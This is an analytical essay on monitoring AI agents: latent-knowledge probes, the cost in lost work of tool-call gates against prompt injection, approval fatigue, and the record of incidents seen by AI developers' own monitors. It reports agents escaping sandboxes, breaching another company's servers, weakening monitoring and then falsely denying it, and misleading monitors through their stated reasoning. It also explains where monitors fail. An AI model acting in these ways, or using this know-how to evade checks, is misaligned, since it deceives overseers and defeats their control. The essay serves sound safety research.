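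The same could happen to a probe for misleading financial advice. If reviewers label the emails, the probe may learn to detect advice that a reviewer would object to. It would do well on tests that use the reviewers' labels but miss misleading advice subtle enough to fool them. Access to the model's internal states would then add nothing in the cases where it is most needed.

A model trained on human writing, and then on people's ratings of its answers, may well compute what people would believe. A probe could read that instead of what the model knows, even if the probe itself, a weighted sum, is too simple to imitate a person.

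Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using human labels in 2022. Their method searches a model's internal states for a feature that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. On average, it answered questions slightly more accurately than the models did when asked directly. However, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many features unrelated to truth also meet this condition. For example, the method sometimes found a feature that tracked what a character in the text believed.

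In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes fitted to cases without Bob could often still find the correct answer in the model's internal states when the model gave the wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe.

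This result is encouraging because a reporter that only learned to repeat the model's stated answer would have failed. It also suggests that people can sometimes label easy cases and rely on a probe for harder ones. But the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions, and the models learned their mistakes from brief extra training. A model that has learned over long training what persuades its reviewers may store that knowledge differently.

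Developers can label some conditions without judging the output, by creating the conditions themselves. For example, they can tell a model to underperform in half of a set of runs and label each run by whether it included that instruction. But a probe trained on these labels may learn to detect the instruction rather than the underperformance, and then miss a model that underperforms without being told to.

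These experiments do not show whether a probe can detect information that a model represents correctly but that the people who labelled the probe's training examples would get wrong. Researchers could approximate that case with software flaws that experts overlooked for years. They would train a probe on the experts' original judgements, including the mistaken ones, and test it on other code in which the same experts had missed a flaw. They would also need evidence that the model had detected the flaw, such as a working attack it wrote. Without that evidence, the probe might have failed only because the model had missed the flaw too.

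## What monitoring costs in usefulness

A company that gives a language model tools to do work won't keep a monitor that stops or delays too much of that work. Some people even argue that monitoring defeats the purpose of using the model, because any monitor good enough to rely on could do the work itself.

### Why keep the model at all?

Ball and colleagues argue that a filter weaker than the model can miss things, but one as powerful as the model could replace it. Somebody would also have to make sure the filter was aligned, meaning that it did what people intended, which is the problem the filter was supposed to solve.

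Ball and colleagues use this argument against the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) to guard agents with a "Scientist AI", an AI that has no goals of its own. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the agent, since a guardrail as intelligent as the agent would probably cost about as much to run.

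Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the agent cannot easily get around it. But they also give reasons to keep the guardrail separate from the agent. They expect other people to build agents despite the risks, so the choice may not be theirs. They also think a dangerous agent needs goals and ways to act on the world as well as intelligence. The Scientist AI can only return probabilities. To make it do an agent's work, somebody would have to keep asking it what an agent would do next and carry out the answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that this would turn it into an agent, and it was supposed to be trustworthy because it wasn't one.

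The dilemma leaves out the other qualities, besides capability, that make a monitor useful. A company's auditor could often keep the books as well as the bookkeeper, but the company doesn't replace the bookkeeper with the auditor. The auditor is useful because she can't move the money and gains nothing from a false entry.

Bengio and colleagues likewise give reasons to trust the Scientist AI that don't depend on superior ability. Its training would not reward it for anything that happens in the world after it answers. It would keep no memory between questions, and each question would have a single correct probability, so it couldn't choose between equally good answers to influence people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summed up the approach as making AI safe by building honesty into it.

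Nobody has built the full system. The short-term version would be an existing language model with extra training, which Bengio and colleagues admit would not be perfectly reliable. They also leave open whether the guardrail would work against an agent that hides its goals. For stronger guarantees, they suggest starting with an agent made from a Scientist AI. Here they partly concede Ball and colleagues' point, because this would replace the untrusted agent.

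The guardrail would also reduce the model's usefulness somewhat by design, because it blocks an action likely to break a rule under even one plausible reading. For example, a rule against sharing personal data might or might not cover first names. If the stricter reading counts as plausible, the guardrail may block every email that greets its recipient by first name.

Many monitors avoid the dilemma more simply. The gate that enforces the daily cap checks one property and can't write the assistant's emails. A monitor can also be able to check work it couldn't produce, like the schoolchild who multiplies 83 by 97. A company that trusts a very capable model but can't afford to use it for everything can have it review one action in a hundred. Even a monitor identical to the agent may need little compute, because its verdict can be one word long, while the agent may need thousands of words of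 reasoning to produce the action.

Any learned monitor leaves open the question of who checks it. But a monitor that can only allow or refuse the agent's actions has few ways to do harm. It can block good work, or it can let through a bad action the agent proposes.

### A gate in live runs

To measure how much monitoring reduces usefulness, Ray used a gate to screen an agent's tool calls while it worked. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the tasks came from AgentDojo's four settings: banking, the chat program Slack, travel and office work. Each episode combined a user's task with a prompt injection. A judge model scored every proposed tool call, and the gate dropped any call whose score reached a threshold. Ray ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates, one using a 3-billion-parameter judge and the other a 7-billion-parameter judge.

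| Gate | Calls stopped | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The 3B gate prevented nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The 7B gate reduced task completion only slightly, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. Ray gave the 3B judge a stricter threshold (0.5 compared with 0.7), so it wasn't necessarily the better judge.

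The gate reduced usefulness most clearly in office work, where no attack succeeded in any of the 560 episodes even without a gate. The 3B gate had nothing to prevent, but it stopped 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. In banking, it stopped 91% of calls, yet task success fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%. The share of calls stopped is therefore a poor measure of lost work, perhaps because an agent may keep repeating a blocked call and each repeat is counted.

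Ray also tried a larger judge, Gemma-2-9B, at three thresholds on banking and Slack, but it didn't solve the problem. At the strictest threshold in banking, it stopped 35% of calls and lowered task success from 41% to 33%. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144, which could easily be chance.

Defences that stop similar shares of attacks can affect an agent's usefulness very differently. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) gives figures for defences built into AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent on 76 tasks. Without a defence, the agent completed 67.1% of ordinary tasks. With a classifier that looks for prompt injections, the agent completed only 42.1%, and 7.9% of attacks succeeded. With a filter that uses a model to pick the tools a task needs before work starts, the agent completed 69.7%, and 6.5% of attacks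 succeeded. The filter chooses tools once, from the task description, so it has fewer chances to interrupt useful work.

The guards tested in *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity, also differed in how much they reduced usefulness. One reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but it reduced completed tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. Another reduced successful attacks to 2 and completed tasks only to 22. The drop in completed tasks with CaMeL also varied widely between tests.

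### What an agent does after a block

A blocked agent may give up, find an acceptable way to do the task, or try something worse. To look for such changes, Ray reran the 389 banking, Slack and travel episodes and compared each one with and without a gate. With the 3B gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the 7B gate seemed to create almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

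Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking made the agent take a different path. But some of them may have succeeded by chance, since the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 when he repeated the episodes without a gate.

Tests on recorded runs can't show how an agent reacts to a block, because nothing was blocked during the recording. Suppose two assistants each try to email a customer list to an attacker. If a gate blocks the email, one assistant gives up, while the other tries to send the list in the reference field of a payment. Without a gate, their recordings are identical, and so is a monitor's accuracy on them. But the gate has to catch only one violation from the first assistant and at least two from the second. Ray proves that no method can always determine how much usefulness is lost for a given level of safety from such recordings and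 the monitor's scores alone.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* explains that replaying a recorded run overstates a gate's safety if the agent would have found a way around the block, and overstates the lost usefulness if the agent would have found an acceptable way to finish. The replayed test of Tether has the same limitation.

A gate can limit risk with less loss of usefulness if it takes its earlier decisions into account. Ray calculated this for a simple model of an agent that may retry after a block. With the risk of a violation held at 5%, a gate that used the whole history lost less than half as much usefulness as one that applied the same threshold every time.

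Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, deals with retries. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where most actions need no approval, and a second agent reviews any action that would go beyond it. OpenAI reports that the first agent receives the reviewer's reasons for a refusal and often finds a safer way to continue. The first agent might also use those reasons to find wording that gets past the reviewer, so OpenAI stops a run after repeated refusals.

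### When blocking helps the agent finish

A gate can even raise task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four small gates on airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The model receives the airline's rules in a document, but the tools don't enforce them. If the model cancels a booking against the rules, the tool makes the change without an error, and the model may report success. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

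The gates are short Python functions that check a proposed call's arguments against the database. One allows a cancellation only if the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken permit it. The others check baggage changes, block changes to the number of passengers, and stop the agent from changing a record it hasn't read. When a gate refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and can try again.

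With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs per condition. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts in the first test, compared with 8% without the gates. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated that test.

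Most of the gain came on the 26 tasks where at least one gate blocked a call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be chance.

These gates helped because the forbidden action would have made the run fail anyway. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, so a run with an improper cancellation fails even if the agent does everything else correctly. Blocking the cancellation keeps the database intact and gives the agent another chance. The gate also has the facts it needs. In one task where the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation, agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The judges in Ray's reruns had to estimate from text whether a call was suspicious, and they often stopped calls the task required.

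A hand-written gate can still block calls wrongly. Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the correct solutions and found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. They credit the cancellation gate with nearly all the improvement, but removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, so it isn't clear how much of the gain it explains.

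The result also depends on having tools that carry out forbidden actions unless something blocks them. In a set of shop tasks, where the tools already enforced most of the rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. That difference could be chance, and a bug in the gates explains much of it. Reddy and colleagues also used the same airline tasks to write the gates and to test them. They didn't test whether emphasising the rules in the prompt would have worked as well, at least when the user isn't lying. Blocking an action also doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover. On one airline task, the agent was refused repeatedly and failed all five attempts.

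### People who approve without reading

A gate can ask a person to approve a doubtful action instead of blocking it. Claude Code did this by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A test with planted dangerous commands provides better evidence. Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's data, reports that only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped a dangerous command. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's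 language model blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers may take less care than programmers working on their own computers, but the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they seem to read some requests carefully. A company may make better use of a person's attention by asking them to decide on one plan rather than fifty commands.

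Fewer interruptions may also help programmers get more done. Anthropic says that at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the programmers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But programmers who choose auto mode may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

### A hundred steps without a false alarm

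A false-block rate that seems small for one action can interrupt many long tasks. If a monitor wrongly blocks each acceptable action with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, an agent completes 100 acceptable steps without interruption with probability

(1 − f)^100.

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's figure that auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions on real traffic. At that rate, a task of 100 actions has a 0.996^100, or about 67%, chance of running without a wrongful block, so about one in three such tasks stops at least once. At 1%, the chance falls to 37%. For a 95% chance, the monitor could wrongly block only about one action in 2,000. Tether's 4.7% was a share of whole runs, so it isn't comparable with these per-action rates.

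False blocks, like misses, tend to cluster in practice. At the same average rate, clustering would let more tasks run without interruption but would stop a few repeatedly.

The rate of wrongly blocked actions also depends on the kind of work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on tasks such as restarting services and deleting old files, with instructions that ranged from specific to vague. Auto mode wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions, or 19.8%, so a company whose requests are often vague can't rely on the 0.4% figure.

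Reviewing fewer actions greatly reduces interruptions. Suppose 95 of the 100 steps stay inside a sandbox and only 5 need review. OpenAI says Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Even if every refusal were a mistake, the chance of no interruption would be 0.99^5, or about 95%. OpenAI also reports that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than when people approve actions themselves.

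### Delay and computing cost

Checks like those Reddy and colleagues wrote make no calls to a language model, so they add almost no delay. A learned monitor adds more, because a gate has to wait for its result. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that auto mode may slightly affect token use, cost and delay for tool calls.

Auto mode limits the loss of usefulness by reviewing actions in two stages. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, the first stage outputs a single token and wrongly flags about 8.5% of acceptable actions. Only flagged actions go to a more careful second stage. After that stage, 0.4% of acceptable actions are still blocked, so it must clear about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. If a careful review took 20 times as much compute as a quick one, an acceptable action would take 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units of compute on average, compared with 20 if every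 action were reviewed carefully.

Claude Almanac describes a monitor that was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, whichever model the user had chosen. Its price per token therefore doesn't rise when a user switches to a more capable and expensive agent, although the capability gap between monitor and agent may grow.

Using less computing power can take up more of people's time. When OpenAI built a model to review code, it found that showing the reviewer only the changed lines gave the fastest reviews but often hid how the change affected the rest of the program. When GPT-5 could read the whole project and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

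Whether the slower review is worth it depends on how much time programmers lose to each false block. Suppose it adds 10 seconds to each action and lowers the false-block rate from 5% to 1%. If a programmer loses 5 minutes to each false block, the lower rate saves an average of 12 seconds per action, slightly more than the delay. If the programmer can clear a false block in one minute, the lower rate saves only 2.4 seconds per action, and the faster review is better.

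## What the developers' own monitors have caught and missed

The companies that build the most capable language models also use them as agents on their own computers, where the agents write code, run experiments and take tests. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described how they monitor these agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents. These incidents provide some evidence from real work about whether monitors fail because they are less capable than the models they watch.

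A capable monitor can still fail if it never receives the model's action, if nobody acts on its correct alarm in time, or if somebody has altered it. Capability matters most when the monitor receives an action and misjudges it. According to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, Google DeepMind wants to measure monitoring by similar categories, namely coverage, ability to detect misbehaviour and response time.

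Google DeepMind's plan, published in June, treats agents like potentially disloyal employees. A prototype reviewed about a million completed tasks by coding agents. The company says most of the behaviour the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent. Diario TI found no published outside review of the system, so most of the useful evidence comes from the other two companies.

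### An attack with the monitors switched off

In July, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and got past OpenAI's controls, which should have kept them off the internet. They coordinated through an improvised message board and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had monitors for this sort of misbehaviour but hadn't turned them on for its internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own safeguards here, but the claim is plausible, since breaking into another company's servers is an obvious form of misbehaviour. If the claim is right, OpenAI already had a monitor capable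 of detecting the incident.

On 27 June, weeks before the breach, a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, but the on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff underestimated what the warning meant, but it was correct, even though the tool was probably far less capable than the agents.

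### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI expanded its monitoring considerably after the attack. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers. The early ones are cheap and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases:

1. Activation probes look for signs of misbehaviour in the agent's internal states. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
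2. A reviewer, which is a language model, reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the watched agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The probes are much weaker than the watched model. The reviewer and the investigators could be weaker than the agent or equal to it, depending on which models OpenAI uses. Earlier in 2026, the company used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. Such a monitor falls behind when the agents move to a newer model, unless the company upgrades it too.

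The later layers also have advantages other than ability. The investigating agent can spend longer on a case than the reviewer and sees more of the history. Ordinary software records the network logs, so even if the monitored agent persuades a reviewer that it only looked up some documentation, the log will still contain the address it contacted.

OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. If the probes can't detect a particular kind of misbehaviour, each instance has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. The chance that at least one of 20 independent instances does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover repeated misbehaviour, but it is unlikely to stop a rare, serious act. The most advanced training runs and internal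 Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every evaluation, every environment with tools and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In the most advanced training runs, the reviewer checks an agent when it finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Because these layers mostly work after an action has taken effect, they can limit the damage from a long attack, but they do not hold each action for approval before it runs.

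### The replay and a real escape

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident, according to Business Today.

A replay of a known incident favours the monitors, because OpenAI had studied the attack closely before it finished expanding them and knew what they would have to find. No outsider has published a check of the result. The replay also shows only when an alert would have gone out, not what people would have done with it. In June they received an alert and let the test continue. Still, 30 hours is ample time to stop a run, and the monitors would have sent the alert without waiting for the breach itself.

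A case from September is better evidence because nobody had chosen it in advance. During a training run, a model exploited a misconfigured network to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run continued. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

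Monitoring and response both worked, although containment had failed. But in 18 minutes, the assistant with access to email could have sent a customer list to thousands of people. An escape to the internet is also comparatively easy to recognise. And one success reveals little about the miss rate, since a monitor that missed half of all such escapes would still have had an even chance of catching this one.

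### How little some monitors receive

Anthropic deliberately monitors its agents with weaker models. Its August 2026 risk report describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards. Another monitor searches training data for cases where a model cheated to earn a reward. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor, which avoids the incentive that led an agent to hide its cheating in OpenAI's experiment.

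How much the monitors receive varies enormously. rud.is (2026), a cybersecurity blog, lists the rates from the report:

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent programs | Claude Opus 4.6, reading only the output | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, reading only the output | 5% |
| Important tool calls from common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the prompt as well | 25% |
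| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the prompt as well | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the prompt as well | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The sampling mattered in Anthropic's own incidents, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Diario TI reports that those tests were in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, so the monitor would have skipped about 499 of every 500 items. If a run produces 100 items and the sampling is independent, the chance that the monitor reviews at least one is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. A run would need nearly 350 items for that chance to reach 50%.

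A monitor as capable as the agent would have skipped the same items, and it might have made coverage worse. If it cost five times as much to run as Opus 4.8, the same budget would have paid for a rate of only 0.04%. If a company can't afford to review everything, a weaker monitor that reads more may well catch more, at least when the misbehaviour is as obvious as a break-in.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments and designed it so that models don't gain a reason to evade it.

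A different safeguard at Anthropic had a similar fault. The company has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. These filters judge people's requests rather than agents' actions, but again the lapse was not due to limited ability.

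METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems, examined Anthropic's monitoring in March. In July and August, it examined OpenAI's monitoring with Redwood Research. The reviewers found gaps in coverage at both companies. In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards. It also found that people were reviewing cases days late.

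Some discoveries took much longer. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and the company found out 72 days later, on 28 September. At OpenAI, a model used access keys without permission after finding them in public code. The company discovered this after ten days, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. It took 22 days to discover that another model's notes to itself included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. The dates alone don't show whether a monitor missed these actions or people were slow to examine what it flagged.

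### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

The clearest misjudgement concerns an incident with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't. Diario TI suggests that reasoning that justifies an action can mislead the monitor.

Baker and colleagues found the reverse with a coding agent that wrote openly about cheating. Reasoning such as "this server must be part of the exercise" instead gives the monitor an innocent explanation that it might not have generated itself, and the model may sincerely believe it.

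The monitor did much better with less to read, so its limited capability can't have been the only obstacle. It may still have contributed, because a more capable monitor might have rejected the excuse. A cheaper precaution than using a more capable monitor is to have the same one judge each action twice, with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if either verdict is suspicious. This would cause more false alarms, but we can't tell how many more from one incident.

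The 1% is also a share of actions, not incidents. In a run of 300 actions it would mean three flags, which is enough to expose the run if somebody looks at them, but not much use if they are among hundreds of false alarms.

### Agents that weakened monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, one using GPT-6.1 Sol and the other GPT-6 Astra, had weakened monitoring earlier that month while doing ordinary engineering work. The Astra agent later wrongly told its user that it had not.

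The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and then, in OpenAI's words, "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". Neither agent was attacking anything. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, and nothing stopped the runs automatically.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* quotes the company as saying, "we don’t yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The agents may not have understood why the monitoring mattered, or may have had a tendency to avoid it. OpenAI plans to compare how agents behave in paired tests, run them repeatedly from the same point, and examine their activations. Clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding, but a model with a tendency to avoid oversight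 could look for another way to do so.

The monitor that watches OpenAI's coding agents runs in a separate service they cannot reach, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. The two agents weakened monitoring within the software they were working on. The systems an agent builds or starts can therefore go unmonitored even when the agent itself is monitored.

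OpenAI has changed Auto-review, its reviewer for Codex, to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also wants a written argument that monitoring is adequate for every category of work, and wants to automatically shut down any work that falls short. Work would then stop if monitoring were missing, much as a host program can refuse an email that arrives without a certificate.

### Sorting the cases by cause

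| Case | What happened | Would a more capable monitor have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July attack | The behaviour monitors were not running | No |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | The alarm was correct, but staff let the test continue | Perhaps, by explaining the danger better |
| Claude models' access to real systems | The traffic had a 0.2% sampling rate | No |
| Anthropic's filters on contractor conversations | The filters were not running | No |
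| The Mythos 5 incident | The monitor misjudged most of the actions | Perhaps |
| OpenAI's October cases | Agents altered the monitoring | Probably not, unless it acted as a gate |
| The false police report and OpenAI's late discoveries | People found out after days or weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI's September escape | The monitors and responders worked | Not needed |

Most of the known failures were not caused by a lack of ability. Several violate Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, which include checking every access and resisting tampering. A monitor can't check every access if nobody has switched it on or if it receives only one item in 500. OpenAI's separate service partly prevents tampering by the agents it watches, but the October cases show that the protection must also cover whatever those agents build.

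The Mythos 5 case bears on his requirement that people can analyse the monitor completely. The monitor's flags fell from half of the actions to one in a hundred when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning. The developers had to run the monitor to discover this, because nobody could have worked it out from the monitor's weights.

Anderson's reference monitor avoids late responses because it decides before an access happens and needs no one on duty. The developers have mostly accepted the delay in return for fewer interruptions. OpenAI admits that, outside its most advanced training runs, alerts don't always reach people promptly. In November it announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". Tools like that can speed up a response, but in June the staff could have stopped the test and chose not to.

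### Cases that nobody has found

These incidents are only the failures that somebody noticed, and some kinds of failure are much easier to notice than others. Anyone who checks the records can see that a monitor was switched off. But if a monitor approves a subtly misleading analysis, the mistake is found only if someone else judges the analysis more accurately than the monitor did. The record of 2026 could therefore look the way it does even if weak monitors regularly missed subtle harm.

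Most of the incidents that came to light were also crude. A monitor doesn't need to be sophisticated to flag a break-in or a false police report once it receives the evidence. This supports using weaker monitors against such behaviour, but it isn't evidence that they can recognise bad research or a well-hidden fault in a program.

The companies also choose what to publish. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that the six cases it released in September "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". Any OpenAI employee can now propose a case for publication, but technical staff decide which ones to publish. Anthropic's August report disclosed much that embarrassed the company. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it mildly encouraging, assuming Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it".

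The published rates are hard to interpret. OpenAI's monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have phrased such instructions in ways the monitors were less likely to catch. OpenAI's December post *How we measure alignment* warns that "monitors may miss misbehavior" and that internal work may not resemble work elsewhere.

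Outside investigations help, although they depend on the companies for access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. METR (2026) explains that the visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out limitations in the earlier data. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a similar assurance about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

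The disclosures can show that a type of failure occurs, but not how common it is compared with the others. To estimate that, outsiders would have to examine at length a random sample of the runs that no monitor flagged. If they found no misbehaviour in 3,000 such runs, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contained misbehaviour they could recognise. OpenAI already audits some of its current internal traffic.
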